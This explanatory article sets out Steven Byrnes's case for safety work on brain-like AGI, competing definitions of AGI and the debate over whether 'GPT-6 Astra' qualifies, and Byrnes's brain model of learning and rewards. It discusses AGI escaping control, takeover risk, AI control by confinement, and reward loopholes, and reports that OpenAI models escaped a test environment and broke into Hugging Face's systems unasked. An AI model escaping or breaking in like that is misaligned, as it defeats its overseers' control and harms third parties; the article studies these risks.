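# Brain-like AGI and the case for safety work before AGI exists

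## What AGI safety is, and the claim about brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could figure out and do the range of things that people and groups of people can, though definitions differ. AGI safety is work to prevent catastrophic accidents with such systems, meaning catastrophic outcomes that their builders did not want. Brain-like AGI is a possible form of AGI that nobody has built. It would think and learn by the same main principles as the human brain, whether its engineers copied those principles from neuroscience or discovered them independently.

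Some people think that researchers should already be working out how to make such a machine safe. They argue that brain-like AGI is plausible enough to plan for, that an accident with it could be catastrophic, even causing human extinction, and that the safety work will take so long that it must begin before the machine exists. Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit in California, has argued this at greatest length and gave "brain-like AGI" its present sense. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Steven Byrnes*, he has a physics PhD from Berkeley and has worked as a physicist in universities and industry. Byrnes writes in *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety* that he became interested in the subject in 2019 and took it up in his free time.

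His main statement of the argument is a series of 15 blog posts, about as long as a 300-page book, which he first published in early 2022 and also released as a preprint, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. The opening post gives definitions and motivation, the next six cover neuroscience, and the last eight apply it to safety and end with a list of open problems. Byrnes revised the series in July 2024 and more extensively in January 2026, and he last revised the opening post in June 2026.

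Some of the changes reflect a shift in the debate. Byrnes (2026) recalls in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that in 2022 he hardly needed to defend the idea that AI systems exploit loopholes in the goals people set them, because everyone in the field had seen it happen. Chatbots then appeared that mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way, and many people concluded that the problem was solved. The revised series adds a passage on why he thinks the chatbots' good behaviour will not carry over to brain-like AGI.

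In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes says he has worried about the same chain of events since 2019. In his view, human intelligence comes from one large, fairly uniform learning procedure centred on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He thinks this procedure is more powerful than the ones behind today's chatbots, and that nobody yet knows how it works. He says someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or reinvent something similar, which will lead to AGI and then superintelligence. Hardly anyone would dispute that the workings are still unknown, but most of the rest is contested, including the neuroscience. Byrnes expects Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists to reject his view that the cortex starts life with no useful skills built in.

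### One team and one machine

Byrnes considers a single team trying to create a single AGI. He defines the technical safety problem as making it possible for that team to succeed without a catastrophe that nobody wanted, such as an AGI that escapes their control and copies itself around the internet. In the 2024 revision of *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, he treats this as an extreme case of a familiar problem. Programmers routinely write code that does things nobody intended. They call a local fault a bug, and one that runs through the whole program a fundamentally flawed design. Byrnes claims that AGI code may be unusually prone to the second kind of fault, with far more at stake.

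This definition leaves out much of what people usually fear from AI, including misuse. If a murderer orders an AGI to kill everyone and the AGI obeys, AGI safety has technically succeeded. Byrnes concedes that this sounds odd, but points out that "nuclear weapons safety" does not cover a deliberate, authorised launch either. His definition also excludes builders who know the right precautions and skip them, as the operators did at Chernobyl, and competition, which can push even sensible companies to cut corners because a rival will get there first. Byrnes considers all of these problems serious. He thinks out-of-control AGIs are likely to appear even if a safe method exists, because somebody careless or hurried will not use it.

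So a full solution to the technical problem would give careful builders a way to build AGI safely, which Byrnes says they don't have now, but it would not make the world safe.

Byrnes also argued that an AGI doing something nobody wants is worse than an AGI doing something that at least one person wants. He made this argument in *“Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” blog post series*, on the forum of Numenta, a company that builds AI from theories of the brain. He had human extinction in mind as the comparison, and most readers will probably agree with him, but this is a moral judgement. He acknowledges that some people reject it, including those who care above all about preventing extreme suffering. Someone who fears permanent tyranny more than extinction might reject it too.

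### Why safety and alignment are different things

Writers on AI often use "safe" and "aligned" as if they were the same word. Byrnes separates them. An AGI is aligned if its motives are the ones its designers had in mind, whatever those were: to obey a supervisor, say, or just to design a better solar cell. It is safe if what it actually does causes no catastrophic accident, as the designers themselves would judge it. Alignment concerns what the system is trying to do and safety concerns what happens. (Byrnes means "trying" and "wanting" literally here. He holds that a brain-like AGI would want things in the same everyday sense in which a person wants to get out of debt.)

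An AGI can be aligned without being safe. In an example Byrnes borrows from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, people ask a sincerely helpful AGI to design a fusion power plant. It gives them a good design, but nobody thinks to ask whether the same design makes nuclear weapons much easier to build.

An AGI can also be safe without being aligned. Suppose a team runs an AGI with unknown and possibly murderous motives inside a sealed box on the sea floor, cuts the power after a set time, hauls up the box and burns it unopened. Nobody gets hurt, but nobody gets anything useful either, and people build an AGI in order to use it. Once someone reads its answers and follows its blueprints, the AGI can affect the outside world through that person, and the box no longer contains it.

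Byrnes thinks that safety and alignment nearly coincide in practice for brain-like AGI. If people could make an AGI that sincerely wanted to help, they could ask it which questions they had forgotten to ask. And every scheme he has examined for achieving safety without alignment seems to him either implausible or so restrictive that it amounts to not building AGI at all.

I̶t is worth noticing how he reaches that second conclusion.

 

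One design Byrnes considers is an AGI that knows all about mathematics and nothing about people. His main objection is that it would be of little help while another group went on to build a dangerous AGI. This objection depends on competition between groups, which he had set aside when he defined the problem. A reader who thinks governments could restrain the other groups has reason to accept more limited designs than Byrnes does. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, disagree with him for a different reason. They argue that developers could probably get important work out of an AI they do not trust by confining it and checking everything it produces. Byrnes replies that their argument relies on features of today's language models that a brain-like AGI would lack.

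Other writers define alignment and safety differently. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* criticizes many researchers for calling an AI "pretty aligned" when they mean only that it follows instructions, a much lower bar than trusting it to act on its own. A commenter in the discussion *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes a paper that uses safety as the wider term, which includes both alignment and human control. But that paper defines alignment by outcomes, as AI that produces all and only what its creators want, so the fusion example might not count as aligned.

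### Some machine-learning ideas

Each time a user marks a message as junk, a spam filter adjusts the numbers it uses to judge the next message. The procedure for adjusting the numbers is the learning algorithm, and the numbers, once they have become useful, are the trained model. Programmers write the learning algorithm but not the trained model. In most deep learning, as Byrnes explains in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), the numbers start out random and the output is garbage until training improves it. He compares this to a blank flash drive, which holds nothing useful until someone saves data to it.

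The distinction matters for safety because it affects how programmers can give an AGI a goal. Suppose they want it to try to cure Alzheimer's disease. The concept "cure Alzheimer's" will be somewhere in a huge set of unlabelled numbers that the learning algorithm produced, so the programmers cannot just write a line of code that points to it.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is first trained to predict text, as a phone's keyboard does on a tiny scale when it suggests the next word. The model learns from enormous amounts of writing by guessing the next word and comparing its guess with the word that actually follows, so the correct answers come from the text itself. A University of Rochester explainer on AI calls this self-supervised learning. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions.

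Reinforcement learning (RL) is more like training a dog with biscuits. The learner tries things and does more of whatever earns a reward. The reward function is the rule that determines when it gets one. Getting that rule right is harder than it sounds. If an owner gives a dog a biscuit every time it stops barking, the dog may learn to bark so that it can stop and get a biscuit.

Byrnes describes the human brain's reward function as the set of innate drives that, for example, make pain bad and eating when hungry good. He argues that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from these drives. He draws a comparison with MuZero, a game-playing program. If its programmers set every reward to zero, it would make random moves forever, and no amount of learning would give it a goal. The builders of a brain-like AGI could likewise write any reward function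 they liked into its code. Byrnes's central worry is that the wrong reward function would produce an AGI that doesn't care whether people live or die, and that nobody yet knows what the right one is.

A world-model is a learned internal picture of how things work that a system can use to predict and plan. Someone who packs a lunch because they suspect the cafeteria will be closed is using one.

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to combine these last pieces, using a world-model to make plans and reinforcement learning to shape which plans it favours. He puts today's LLMs mostly outside the danger he describes. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), he says that LLMs do not choose their actions mainly by reinforcement learning and search. Developers do use reinforcement learning on LLMs, so the difference is one of degree. If LLMs are a different kind of thing, their good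 or bad behaviour is little evidence about how safe a brain-like AGI would be, which makes his view harder to test.

### What there is to decide

Byrnes does not want anyone to build brain-like AGI, though people tend to assume he does because he has worked on it for years. He compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety, who need not like earthquakes, and has said he expects brain-like AGI will probably kill everyone. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, an interview with Byrnes, Shapira puts Byrnes's estimate of the chance of doom at 90%.

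The case for early safety work does not need a number anywhere near that high. It does need answers to a series of questions, and they come most naturally in this order:

1. What would count as AGI?
2. What would make a design brain-like?
3. Will anyone build brain-like AGI, and roughly when?
4. Could a design mistake make it hostile to people?
5. Could it gain power over people who outnumber it?
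6. Would it need superweapons or robot armies to cause human extinction?
7. Is it better to start safety work now or to wait?
8. What useful work can anyone do before AGI exists?

The questions are not equally important. Answering the two about definitions mostly keeps people from misunderstanding each other, and Byrnes says he neither knows nor cares exactly where the line between AGI and lesser AI falls. The question about robot armies affects how bad the worst case is, but an AGI that took control permanently and left people alive would still be a catastrophe. When AGI arrives affects how urgent the work is.

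The argument assumes that brain-like AGI has a real chance of arriving, that a mistake could make it hostile, and that a hostile one could win. Someone who confidently rejects any of these assumptions can dismiss the argument, but doubt alone is a weaker objection. Someone who gave even odds to its arrival, to hostility if it arrived, and to its winning if it were hostile would still be left with a one-in-eight chance of disaster. Whether that is a reason to begin now rather than in twenty years depends on whether people can do useful work today that they would regret having put off.

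## How to tell whether a system is AGI

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference. He meant machines that could rival the human brain in complexity and speed and take over almost any task that needs human intelligence. Hardly anyone noticed, and a few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same phrase independently. He was working with Ben Goertzel and others on a book about AI that could handle many kinds of problem, and they wanted a name to distinguish it from the single-purpose programs of the day. Goertzel had considered "real AI" and "strong AI" instead. Kahn (2026) recounts this history in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*

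The term "AGI" worked well enough as a label for an ambition, because people could see that a chess program lacked general intelligence without knowing exactly where generality began. But people now use the term to judge particular machines. In September 2026, senior executives at Nvidia and OpenAI said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra qualified as AGI. Whether they are right depends heavily on which definition they had in mind, and the main definitions measure quite different things.

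### Legg and Hutter's formula

In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a definition with no reference to human beings at all. Intelligence, they said, is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing its next action given everything it has seen so far. An environment μ is anything that responds to actions and gives rewards, such as a maze or a card game, and E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment, which measures how complicated the environment is. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's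 weight, which halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's final score.

Nobody can calculate this score. Being certain of K(μ) would require checking whether any shorter program generates the same environment. Some of those programs keep running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which will eventually stop. Researchers can therefore find a short program for an environment, but they can't reliably rule out a shorter one. There are also infinitely many environments. Researchers can test an agent on a sample, as José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed with a test built from automatically generated environments, but the result then depends partly on the sample.

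The formula ranks agents but has no threshold for AGI, so even a perfect calculation would not show whether a system is AGI. Legg and Hutter conceded that the formula needed more work before anyone could turn it into a usable test.

### Jobs and profits

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The idea that a machine should be able to do what people get paid for is older than OpenAI, and it is appealing because jobs matter more to people than rewards in simulated mazes.

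It is hard to apply, though, because someone has to decide which work counts and how to compare a machine with the people who do that work now. The list of valuable work also changes as machines get good at the tasks on it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that any evaluation would have to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks.

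OpenAI and Microsoft had a reason to define AGI because Microsoft's investment gave it rights to OpenAI's technology only until AGI was reached. The Information, cited by Kahn, reported that their 2023 agreement defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profits can be checked, but they are a poor measure of intelligence. A company could make that much from a very good advertising system, and it would make nothing from a true AGI that it gave away.

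### Comparisons with people

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed several levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. They rate how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can handle. An "Emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, over a wide range of mental tasks. A "Competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of them. Higher levels require it to match the top tenth of skilled adults, then the top hundredth, and finally to outperform everyone. They rated the language models of the time as Emerging. According to Aguilera Briones (2026) in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, they thought that most earlier ideas of AGI corresponded to Competent, which no public system had then reached.

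The levels help people who define AGI differently agree on how capable a system is. They don't specify which tasks to include, which matters because a system might be excellent at contract law but unable to remember a client from one day to the next.

In 2025 a team led by Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tried to specify the tasks an AI must be able to do to count as AGI. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score AI systems in ten areas, each worth 10%. The areas come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the results of mental tests on people. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%. It did well in areas that depend on knowledge and very badly at storing long-term memories.

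Adding up the scores for each area can mislead. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero in memory storage would score 90%, yet it could not run a month-long project without someone reminding it what it had been doing. Borrowing the list from psychology also carries some risk. The theory behind it describes how abilities differ among people, nearly all of whom can remember the previous day and persist at a task. A machine might lack an ability that psychologists never needed to list because everyone they tested had it.

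In March 2026, DeepMind researchers published another scheme in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It also uses ten abilities, but it reports a separate result for each instead of a total, and it proposes testing systems on tasks their developers cannot access. Kahn reports that a system would have to match the median adult on all ten to count as AGI, so strength in mathematics could no longer make up for weak memory. When the scheme was published, it could not yet be used to judge whether a system was AGI. The researchers announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for better tests of five of the ten abilities.

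### Learning something new

The machine-learning researcher François Chollet thinks that tests of skill measure the wrong thing, because a system can score well after an enormous amount of practice without being good at learning. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, after allowing for what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differed from the old.

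The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, makes puzzles intended to measure this. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its latest set, ARC-AGI-3, players get a simple game with no instructions. They have to try things, watch what changes, work out the aim and reach it. About 500 members of the public took part in the foundation's trials, and people can solve all of the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it.

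ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation says it had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines. The model made its own shorthand for each game's rules and used it to plan its moves, which looks a lot like figuring something out.

Astra's overall score depended on how much information the testers let it retain. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. Its score rose to 99.9% in another setup, which preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long histories. The 96% figure comes from this second setup. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the notes alone.

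"Efficiently" also depends on which resource is counted. Astra used few actions, but its 99.9% run cost almost $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the same sum would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

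### Byrnes's company test

Byrnes's view is close to Chollet's. He firmly prefers to think of AGI as a system that can work out how to do things it doesn't know how to do, rather than one that already knows how to do many things. He argues that exams tend to measure existing knowledge, because a system can usually get an A by having seen nearly everything before.

His definition of AGI is based on the ability to figure things out and get things done without human help. People, for example, never evolved an ability to fly to the moon as birds evolved an ability to build nests, but they worked out how to get there. An AGI system may include robots that it operates remotely. He uses "general" to mean "not specific," as in "in general, Boston is a nice place to live," rather than "universal," as in "a general proof," so he doesn't claim that such a system could do everything.

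Byrnes's example of AGI is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue, with no human intervention. He says existing AI falls comically short of this. He suggests that if people were like today's systems, they could do parts of the job, but angels would have to keep assigning them tasks and putting the project back on course. He expects language models will never manage it, but this is a prediction about how AGI will come about, not part of the definition.

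An AI can't cram for this test, and the person who sets the problem doesn't also break it into convenient pieces. Passing would be very strong evidence of AGI, but failing would show little, because nearly every human would fail too. Byrnes would reply that he is comparing AIs with human societies as well as individuals, which is fair, but it makes the bar much higher than "as good as a person." Success also depends on luck, law and the state of the market. Someone would have to check that the "no human intervention" rule was followed, since an AI that hires people might succeed because a capable employee kept rescuing it. The result would also arrive years after the ability did, too late to serve as a warning.

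Byrnes's test requires an AI to grow a company to $1 billion in annual revenue by itself over years. The test would be far easier if the company only had to be worth $1 billion, because a brief craze could produce that valuation without that much revenue from paying customers. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, when an AI might start a technology business and build it up until it was worth $1 billion. Huang answered that it could happen now and that AGI had been achieved, adding that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay worth that much. Later in the same conversation, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

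Results from AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, are still a long way from Byrnes's example. OpenAI calls Astra the world's best model at using a computer and reports scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests that skill, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that five figures in the launch announcement changed after publication, so the company's numbers need some caution. Even perfect scores would not be the same as running a business, because someone else chose each task and decided what counted as finishing it.

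In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. This is worrying, and it is better evidence for the view that agents can already act on their own. A break-in is still a much narrower task than running a firm for years.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra qualifies

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that people might look back on this as the time when someone created AGI, and that "for me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's CEO, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen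 Huang has declared*, 2026).

Neither Brockman nor Huang defined AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman admired Turing for proposing a test instead of trying to say what intelligence is, and he agreed with the interviewer that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled. According to TechSpot, Huang had recently said on an earnings call that AGI was a senseless milestone, but also that it had already arrived for certain tasks. Huang sells the chips, and his post promised 400,000 more. His financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but his announcement adds nothing to the evidence from the tests.

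The definitions above give mixed answers on whether Astra is AGI. The table applies each one to the results that were public in the weeks after launch.

| Definition or test | Is Astra AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's formula | No answer | Nobody can compute the score, and it has no pass mark |
| OpenAI's charter | Unsettled | The published scores cover a small part of paid work |
| $100 billion in profits | Not yet | OpenAI was burning cash in 2025, and Astra had only just launched |
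| Morris's levels | Emerging at least, perhaps Competent | The higher level needs evidence across most mental tasks |
| Hendrycks's ten areas | Unknown | The 57% score belongs to GPT-5, an older model |
| Burnell and colleagues' profile | Unknown | Half of the abilities still needed better tests in March |
| ARC Prize's definition | Yes for its games, unproven beyond them | Astra beat the human baseline on actions, but the definition covers any skill |
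| Byrnes's company example | No | Astra has not founded a company and run it unaided |

This table has more blanks than refusals. Two people could agree about every score and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI, because they assume different results for the blanks.

Several people and organisations warned against filling them too quickly. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Mike Knoop, another of its co-founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet." The AGI Society, which runs conferences and a journal on the subject, assessed Astra against a long list of tests researchers have proposed since Turing. Its report, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), concludes that no generally accepted test exists and that some of the abilities people have proposed testing had not been tested directly in Astra. For Turing's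 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, the society could offer evidence only from earlier GPT models.

The society also raised the problem of attributing one system's abilities to another. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof for a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model had produced the proof, and Astra helped check it. Anyone who credits Astra with the proof is judging its generality by the combined abilities of two systems.

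According to CNA, Legg also thinks the announcement was premature, although he sees a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028. He has described minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental things people can typically do. This definition requires breadth, so he could be as impressed by Astra as Huang is and still disagree with him. Legg works for one of OpenAI's main rivals, but he was using the term this way long before Astra appeared.

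Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent sceptic, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions." Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have set out ten very different tasks and count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of these look more like tests of superintelligence, and accuses independent experts of raising the standard each time a machine gets close to meeting it.

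This criticism applies to Byrnes too, who has said openly that he wants to move the goalposts. That can be reasonable, because a test that a system can pass without having the ability it was meant to detect is a bad test and should be replaced. It becomes an excuse only if the replacement keeps changing too. Byrnes's company example is at least definite enough that a language model that met it would disprove his prediction about language models.

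Under his definition, if Astra can't run a company on its own, it isn't the kind of machine he warns about, so its good behaviour so far doesn't show that he was wrong.

### Is the idea of AGI a mistake?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that the whole debate about how to define AGI rests on a false assumption, that people are general. They use chess as an example. Magnus Carlsen is the best human player ever, but an ordinary computer program can easily beat him, so he is good only compared with other people, who are bad at chess. They argue that evolution made humans very adaptable within the range of things that mattered for survival, and that people think they are general because they can't see what lies outside that range.

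Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses being general with being universal. They say a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that all three are always limited, and that within those limits a person can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues are right about that, but it has little effect on Byrnes's definition, which doesn't require universality. A person who can learn medicine or plumbing, or can start a company, is general in the "not specific" sense even if Carlsen loses to a laptop at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are quibbling over a word. They answer that the word sets the goal for a whole field, and a field that aims to imitate people may aim too low. That is a reasonable worry for someone planning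 research, but the goal they propose instead, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence," would if anything need more safety work, because it could learn to beat people at anything important that people do.

They want a definition to be achievable, consistent and possible to assess, and they list how each existing definition fails. But the list is untidy, because it includes the sentence from OpenAI's charter twice, once credited to Morris's team and rejected as inconsistent, and once credited to OpenAI and rejected as impossible to assess.

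*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) raises a more technical objection. It argues that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to measure success, and what resources the system may use. Legg and Hutter's formula shows why the frequency of tasks matters. It gives simple environments the most weight, and different weights could put the same two agents in a different order. Majumdar also shows that a very small change in the mix of tasks can take away a system's claim to AGI if it adds tasks where the system's performance collapses. The gap between Astra's two scores illustrates why resources matter, since the games stayed the same and only what the model could carry from move to move changed.

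He also argues that no procedure can reliably certify AGI, including one that the AGI runs on itself. He bases this on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no single method can correctly decide any nontrivial question about the behaviour of every possible program. The theorem rules out a guarantee that works for all programs, but it is still possible to gather good evidence about one system on stated tasks. Engineers learn a lot from testing software, for example, even though the theorem also applies to whether a program will ever crash.

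Aguilera Briones thinks that no amount of evidence alone will settle whether a system is AGI, because the definitions express different views about what counts as an achievement. In a trial using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim that current systems were AGI passed under a performance-based definition but failed under definitions based on Hendrycks's areas and Chollet's idea of learning. One person did the scoring, so others might get different results. Still, the evidence matters more than this suggests. In about a year, the answer on Chollet's measure went from a plain no to a yes for Astra on one kind of game.

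Byrnes can accept much of this because his argument doesn't depend on an exact line between AGI and other systems. Some adults can run a shipping company and toddlers can't, even though there is no exact age at which people become able to. His argument requires only that machines could exist well beyond the borderline cases, with all the abilities that people and societies have. None of these papers refutes that claim. Majumdar's point about specifying the tasks helps make it more precise, since the tasks that matter for safety are ones like making long plans and carrying them out when people object.

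A vague boundary causes trouble mainly for people who have to act while a system is somewhere near it, and Astra may be.

### Decisions that need a line

Contracts that refer to AGI need a definition of it, as OpenAI and Microsoft discovered. Bets and forecasts need one too, because someone eventually has to say who won. Wording can greatly change forecasts. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 69 years earlier than the median date for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report that language models drafted and people checked, concludes that differences in definition explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. People with the same definition and the same information still come to very different views.

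Governments also need thresholds for when a law starts to apply, but "AGI" is a bad one because a company that would profit from the announcement, or face new rules because of it, has a strong reason to argue about the word. Aguilera Briones recommends checking who wrote a definition and who can certify or change it. Sarma and colleagues would tie decisions to observable events, such as an AI completing software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or AI systems doing more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revisit plans that assume AGI is a long way off, even if people disagreed about whether it had arrived.

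Safety teams need a similar threshold when they decide how much freedom to give a system. They need to know whether it can copy itself, break into other computers or keep a plan going for weeks, and a general intelligence score doesn't measure those abilities. Byrnes adds that a system may fail a test on Monday and work out how to pass it by Friday, especially if it keeps learning after release. A test result would then show only the minimum the system can do, so a team that relied on it would have to set the limit well below the level that worried them and keep testing.

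Researchers can decide whether to begin safety research, and study what could go wrong with AGI, without identifying exactly when a machine becomes AGI. They may waste some effort if they start too soon.

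## How to tell whether a design is brain-like

The term "brain-like" describes how a system works, whereas definitions of AGI describe what it can do. People can therefore ask whether a design is brain-like even when the system is far too weak to count as AGI or exists only on paper.

By brain-like AGI, Byrnes means AGI that runs on the main principles of learning and decision-making that give people their general intelligence. The system has to resemble the brain in its algorithm, the procedure it follows. Two programs that alphabetise a list by the same steps are the same kind of program, even if they were written independently and run on different chips. So a design can be brain-like whether engineers copied the brain's principles or reinvented them.

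This leaves out most of a brain's recognizable features. Real neurons signal to each other in brief electrical spikes, but a brain-like AGI could do the same job with ordinary computer arithmetic. It doesn't need to copy a particular person's brain or include every part of one. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, holds more than half of the brain's neurons, yet Byrnes points out in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* that people can live independently and hold down a job without it. Engineers could also write the learning algorithm themselves instead of rerunning evolution on a computer to find it.

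Some neuroscientists think that intelligence needs a body. Byrnes takes a middle position in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He expects an AGI to need some actions, such as calling up a book and opening it at a certain passage, but he doubts that it needs arms and legs. His example is Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed author and poet who was quadriplegic all his life. Nolan could still see, hear and feel, so his case doesn't show that a mind could manage without any body. Byrnes's better reply is that engineers can give the AGI a virtual or robotic body if it turns out to need one.

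The definition doesn't mention consciousness either. A system that learned and planned in the right way would qualify whether or not it felt anything.

"Main principles" is vague, so a quicker test is useful. When a reader asked Byrnes what makes an algorithm brain-like for his purposes, he said the biggest single factor is whether it does actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. If it does, at least some of his safety analysis probably applies; otherwise, the analysis probably doesn't apply. He wouldn't promise more, because the label covers perhaps a thousand different designs.

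### What the label means

*EfficientZero*, a guide to a game-playing program, describes the basic loop of reinforcement learning, in which the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward at each step and the agent picks an action. The reward only grades what the agent did, without showing what it should have done. Course notes from the Gureckis Lab explain that this makes rewards easy to provide, using the example of a robot that tidies a room. A program can count how many objects the robot has put away, so nobody has to demonstrate each movement.

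"Model-based" means that the agent also has a world-model, so it can try out an action in imagination before taking it. "Actor-critic" means that one part of the system proposes what to do and another part predicts how well it will turn out.

Byrnes uses the term "model-based reinforcement learning" loosely. A child who touches a hot stove and avoids it afterwards is doing reinforcement learning. If she also knows that a certain movement would put her hand on the stove, and plans around it, she is using a model. People obviously do model-based reinforcement learning in this sense. Byrnes concedes that the brain probably doesn't qualify if the term refers only to the specific methods in today's textbooks.

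To explain how the brain does this, he first divides it into two parts. The part he calls the Learning Subsystem makes up over 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions. He thinks it at first produces nothing useful and has to learn everything it does. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It holds evolved instincts encoded in the genes, such as getting goosebumps when cold, and provides the rewards.

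Suppose a hungry woman is sitting at her desk. On Byrnes's account, something like this happens:

1. The actor and the world-model, working together, come up with a thought, such as "I'll walk to the noodle shop." The thought has to fit what she knows and perceives. She can imagine a cat on her desk, but she can't make herself see one.
2. The critic predicts how good the thought is. Byrnes thinks that the critic is one of hundreds or thousands of predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Others predict whether she is about to taste something sweet, for example, or cry.
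3. The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about hunger, pain and so on, and gives an overall verdict. It may adopt the critic's guess or override it.
4. If the verdict is good, the thought persists and starts to control her muscles. If it is bad, the thought disappears and another one takes its place, perhaps "Actually, I'll have the sandwich in my bag."
5. She eats the noodles. The Steering Subsystem supplies a reward, and the difference between what the critic predicted and what happened changes the critic's future predictions.

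The override in step 3 helps explain an experiment on rats. The animals learned to avoid a lever that signalled a squirt of unpleasantly salty water. Researchers then made them short of salt for the first time in their lives, and the rats went straight to the lever, before they could learn that salt now tasted good. A critic relying only on their past experience would have steered them away from it. Byrnes proposes that another predictor signalled that salt was coming, and the Steering Subsystem, which had its own information about the shortage, overrode the critic.

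In the theory, the predictors also explain how people can care a great deal about things the Steering Subsystem has no concept of, such as debt, exam grades or soy sauce. People learn about these things during their lives, so the genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent them. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who explains Byrnes's theory in the magazine Asterisk, imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist, but over the years a Thought Assessor could learn that thoughts of this kind tend to come just before some innate reaction, and then trigger the feeling of shame by itself.

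Laughter may develop in a similar way. A baby laughs when it detects a little danger but is basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. On this theory, adults laugh at jokes and awkward silences because their predictors have learned to find the same mix of danger and safety in much more abstract situations. Researchers have found circuits for laughter in the brains of tickled rats, but the rest is still a hypothesis.

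### How the critic learns

A common way to update a critic uses two lines of arithmetic:

error = reward + γ × next value − current value

new value = current value + learning rate × error

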